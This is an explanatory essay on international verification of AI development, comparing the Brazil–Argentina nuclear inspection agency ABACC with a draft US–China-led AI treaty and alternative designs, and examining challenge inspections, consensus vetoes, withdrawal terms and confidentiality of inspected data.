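Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency. Both secretly developed the means to enrich uranium in the 1970s and 1980s, neither belonged to the NPT, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. Relations improved after civilian governments replaced the generals, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the two presidents visited each other's nuclear plants. In November 1990 the governments announced a common system of nuclear accounts and began reciprocal inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*. They created the joint agency, ABACC, in July 1991 to run the system.

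ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes its working rules:

- A Commission of four, two from each country, sets policy and supervises the staff.
- The two countries take turns, a year at a time, at holding the top post.
- Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones.
- Inspectors work part-time for ABACC. They have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions.

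One official from Brazil and one from Argentina jointly lead each technical section of ABACC, the two countries' nuclear inspection agency, according to *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear*, their ambassadors' request to the UN (Tropepi and Danese, 2025). By its own count, ABACC had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections in 2025. Of the 112 inspections it made in 2024, 17 were unannounced.

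The IAEA also checks both countries. It signed an agreement with them and ABACC in December 1991 that took effect in March 1994. The two agencies carry out joint inspections and share cameras to avoid duplicating work. But under the agreement, as reprinted by the United Nations, the IAEA keeps its own "right and the obligation" to make sure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in both countries. The IAEA could still report a violation if ABACC's Commission split two against two or the two countries agreed to hide it.

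ABACC found no evidence in 2024 that Brazil or Argentina had broken its commitments, but as far as anyone knows, the agency has never had to catch a serious cheat. Brazil's plan to build a nuclear-powered submarine may be a harder test. The head of the IAEA, on a visit there, promised the "highest non-proliferation standards" for the project, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*. Inspectors cannot freely enter a warship to look at its fuel, and military data centres would pose the same problem.

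The United States and China could similarly send inspectors to each other's data centres under a joint agency with a single rulebook. Each government would then see the evidence for itself, and neither could easily claim that the inspectors didn't understand the technology. ABACC thinks its inspectors do better work because they come from the industry. In AI, however, an OpenAI engineer might then examine a data centre used by Moonshot, a Chinese competitor. Brazil and Argentina had a milder version of this confidentiality problem. In 2004 Brazil kept its centrifuges behind panels to protect their design, and the IAEA settled for a view of the surrounding pipes and connections.

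The journal article *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025) describes ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, as the culmination of a rapprochement that began in the 1980s. Neither country had nuclear weapons to give up, and the IAEA already existed to check both. The United States and China are not on such friendly terms, and no outside agency could overrule them.

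### One agreement, with two governments in charge

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts all three nuclear layers into one agreement, although they expect governments would in practice divide its contents among several agreements. Any country could join. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, collect declarations, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them at any time.

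The Council acts only by consensus, so its decisions fail unless both governments agree. The technical body can decide many things by itself, and its decisions stand unless one of the governments vetoes them. This difference matters when the governments disagree or ignore a question.

| Decision | Who takes it | What Washington or Beijing could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the Director-General or pass the budget | Council | Block it |
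| Change a technical definition or inspection method | Technical body | Veto it |
| Change a training cap in an emergency | Director-General, for 30 days | Stop it from lasting longer |
| Approve a permitted but monitored training run | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Refuse approval |
| Order a challenge inspection | Council | Block it |
| Find that a member broke the agreement | Council | Block it |
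| Amend the agreement | Council | Block it |
| Sabotage or attack a banned AI project | Any member | Nothing beforehand, though the Council reviews it later |

The emergency power covers the training caps, the size of cluster that owners must declare, and the boundaries of banned research. If researchers found a method that made small training runs dangerous, the Director-General could lower the cap that day. The new cap would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The draft leaves unclear whether a veto could end the change sooner, and whether the Director-General could make the same change again.

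Before starting a training run large enough to need monitoring, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. This rule would apply everywhere, so even a laboratory in Paris would need American and Chinese approval. The technical body could also pause a run if the model began showing worrying abilities.

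The draft also gives the technical body some of the work that the nuclear suppliers' group does. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Chip sales between members would normally be allowed, and sales to outsiders refused. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both Council governments, because a country could use the machines to produce chips for years after leaving the treaty.

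The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to independently check every member's compliance, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned, unfiltered. As under the ABM Treaty, no member could interfere with another's satellites or hide things from them. Scher and colleagues believe both governments would insist on judging the evidence for themselves, and doubt that an international body could build an intelligence service good enough to replace theirs.

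A member could leave by giving 12 months' notice. Before the year ended, it would have to hand control of its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines to the Council or destroy them under supervision. Scher and colleagues say this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties, and the notice period is three times as long as the one Finke recommends. But a great power that had decided to leave would have little reason to give up its chips.

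### A hidden data centre

Suppose that American intelligence suspects a warehouse in Malaysia of holding 1,000 undeclared H100s, enough to finish a banned training run in about 23 days. Malaysia has joined the agreement. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The United States sends its concern to Malaysia, the Director-General and the Council. Malaysia has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
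2. If the answer is unconvincing, the United States asks for a challenge inspection. The technical body adds what it knows, such as sales records or a tip from an employee.
3. The United States and China both vote for the inspection.
4. Malaysia must open the warehouse within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.
5. Inspectors whom both Malaysia and the United States have approved go in. The technical body keeps lists of suitable people, so that the two do not have to start choosing at this point.
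6. If the inspectors find the chips, the Council can order Malaysia to surrender them, require more monitoring or call for sanctions.

If the Council took two days to vote, inspectors would enter about eight days after the first complaint. A training run that began on the day of the complaint would be about a third finished by then. The United States could save most of a week by asking for the inspection without waiting for Malaysia's explanation. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have to wait much longer for access.

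China would probably vote for this inspection, unless the chips belonged to a Chinese company. If Malaysia had stayed outside the agreement, it would have no duty to open the warehouse. Members could then refuse to sell Malaysia chips, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, disable the site.

If the same warehouse were in Guizhou, in southern China, China would still have to answer within five days, but the inspection would need China's vote. If China voted no, the procedure would stop at step 3. The Council could not declare a violation either, because that also takes consensus. If China suspected a warehouse in Texas, the United States could stop the procedure at the same point. The challenge inspection therefore works against every member except China and the United States, the two most likely to build a dangerous system.

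The United States would still have some options. Its inspectors would keep their access to China's declared data centres, and it would keep receiving the technical body's records. It could try to recruit informants, whom the draft would protect with asylum. It could announce its withdrawal, but the draft would then require it to give up its own chips, even though China was the one that had cheated. General treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty that another party has seriously breached, although China would deny any breach.

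The United States could also act alone. The draft allows any member with credible evidence of a banned project to take "Protective Actions", which range from hacking a data centre to bombing it. Except in an emergency, the member should try sanctions and the UN Security Council first. It must publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the danger has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat such an action as a provocation.

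Scher and colleagues answer the obvious worry by arguing that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. They base the right to act on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but many international lawyers would object that training a model is not an armed attack, which Article 51 requires. China also seems unlikely to respond calmly to an American strike on Guizhou just because it had promised to. The veto blocks a visit by inspectors, the mildest response, but still allows a military strike, the most dangerous one.

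Negotiators could fix part of this by giving each Council member a yearly number of inspections in the other's territory that need no vote. New START allowed each side 18 a year. The draft already allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so negotiators could let members carry out that many without a vote. The voting rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention would not help, because it bars both the accuser and the accused from voting, which would leave no voters on a council of two.

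### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe a possible path with six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China declare some uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals or elections with AI-driven cyberattacks. They start tracking chips and researching inspection methods.
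2. They set up secure channels, warn each other before very large training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and data centres. Other countries begin to report voluntarily.
3. The two governments lead talks on limits and test inspection methods on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Members use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and to deal with problems such as unemployment and concentration of power.
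6. The world builds it, with the new safeguards in place.

The two governments have taken a few of these early steps. In 2026 they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on human involvement in military decisions. They have not announced a promise about cyberattacks, and neither tells the other about upcoming training runs.

A gradual path has nuclear precedents. Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete inspection system that has the legal powers to let governments close its gaps quickly once they want to. But the superpowers took almost 25 years to get from the hotline of 1963 to their first missile inspectors in 1988. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that waiting lets more chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Their scenario has no training limit before stage four, so the earlier stages help only if they are short.

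Even the fourth stage could begin gradually. Members might declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100s within the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 over the next thirty. This would let intelligence agencies concentrate on a few sites at a time, but it would also give anyone with a smaller cluster more time to hide it.

### Other ways to combine them

The United States and China could instead sign a two-party agreement and open it to others later. The 1963 test ban began in much this way. Three governments wrote it, and more than 120 countries have joined. An AI agreement could start with mutual inspections that need nobody's approval. The warehouse in Guizhou would then be easier to reach than under the draft, but the one in Malaysia would be harder, because Malaysia would have no obligations to the two founders until it joined. Later members would also have to accept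 inspection rules that suited two great powers.

National regulators could also do most of the checking, with an international body certifying them, as Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. Aviation shows how a country can be penalized if its regulator falls short. In May 2021 the American aviation authority decided that its Mexican counterpart did not meet international safety standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the Mexican regulator passed in September 2023.

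With certified regulators, Malaysia's own officials would search the warehouse, and the international body would judge how well they did it. That would be a reasonable way to control companies with far fewer international inspectors. It would do little about a government hiding its own project, since the regulator works for that government. If China or the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to restrict trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

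In Finke's example, the NATO countries and China would let a new organisation set the conditions for raising the training cap. This separates the decision to stop from the decision to resume, which two rivals might find hard to make together. He also considers a council of experts who would have to approve a higher cap. But governments might disagree with the experts about how cautious to be, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and would then see the council as a threat to their sovereignty.

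| Design | Parties | Who checks | Decision rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft by Scher and colleagues** | Any state, with the United States and China in charge | Technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and national intelligence | Consensus of the two | Sanctions, then sabotage or force by individual members |
| **US–China agreement, opened later** | Two at first | Each other, with other arrangements for later members | Both founders must agree | Each can respond in kind or leave |
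| **AI version of ABACC** | Two, with an outside agency | Each other's inspectors in a joint agency, and the outside agency | Equal votes in the joint agency, while the outside agency reports separately | Reports to both governments and to the outside agency's board |
| **Certified regulators** | Many states | National regulators, whom an international body audits | The body grants or withdraws certificates | Trade limits on uncertified countries |
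| **Finke's example** | NATO countries and China | Left to other proposals | A new organisation sets conditions for raising the cap | Mainly damage to a violator's reputation |

### Two vetoes

A rule of consensus between rivals can stop an organisation from acting. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates exports of arms and of technology with military uses, also needs everyone's agreement. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the group's control lists. The United States and some allies responded by adopting matching controls outside the group. Under an AI agreement, neither the United States nor China could bypass the other in this way.

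A Council member could obstruct the agency without opposing a particular inspection, by refusing to pass the budget or to agree on a new Director-General. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body from 2017, and by December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear cases. Negotiators could reduce this danger by letting last year's budget and the current Director-General continue until the two governments agreed on a change.

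Scher and colleagues give two arguments for consensus. Changes are quicker when few governments have to agree, and neither government can weaken the limits alone under pressure from its companies. The second argument is sound, but both governments must also agree to lower a cap for more than thirty days, so either could block a reduction while better training methods make the cap less effective. Scheduled yearly cuts would prevent this if both governments had to agree to stop them.

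### Everyone else's voice

Countries outside the Council would have very little say. They could suggest amendments, join debates when the Council invited them, and attend a review conference every three years. Each could also send a representative to the division that decides which research is off limits. But the Council could amend any part of the agreement without their votes. The 1963 test ban gives ordinary members more say, because an amendment needs approval from a majority of all members as well as from each of its three founders.

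Scher and colleagues say that the Council's membership reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and they leave room for other powerful states to bargain for seats. Council members would also pay the whole regular budget, which seems fair but makes the technical body more dependent on the two governments it most needs to watch. Wasil and colleagues found that nuclear and other security bodies usually give advanced countries extra power but also try to represent different regions. The draft does only the first. A larger Council would be fairer, but each new member would add another veto, making deadlock even more likely unless the Council stopped requiring consensus.

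### Who would see the secrets

Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information, so they propose several precautions. Inspectors would not be allowed to take data or storage devices away from a training site. The technical body would log who looked at sensitive files. Military data centres could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, although other members might find that unfair.

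These precautions are weaker than they look, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments, and it can ask a developer for copies of a model during and after a monitored training run. But another article bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A French company therefore could not be sure whether a model it handed over would stay with the technical body or end up with two foreign governments. These models would be fairly small, since larger ones would be banned, but they might still contain valuable medical or industrial work. The treaty could avoid the conflict by having the technical body test such models at the company's site and send the two governments only the results. The two governments would then have to trust the technical body's tests, which the draft was meant to avoid.
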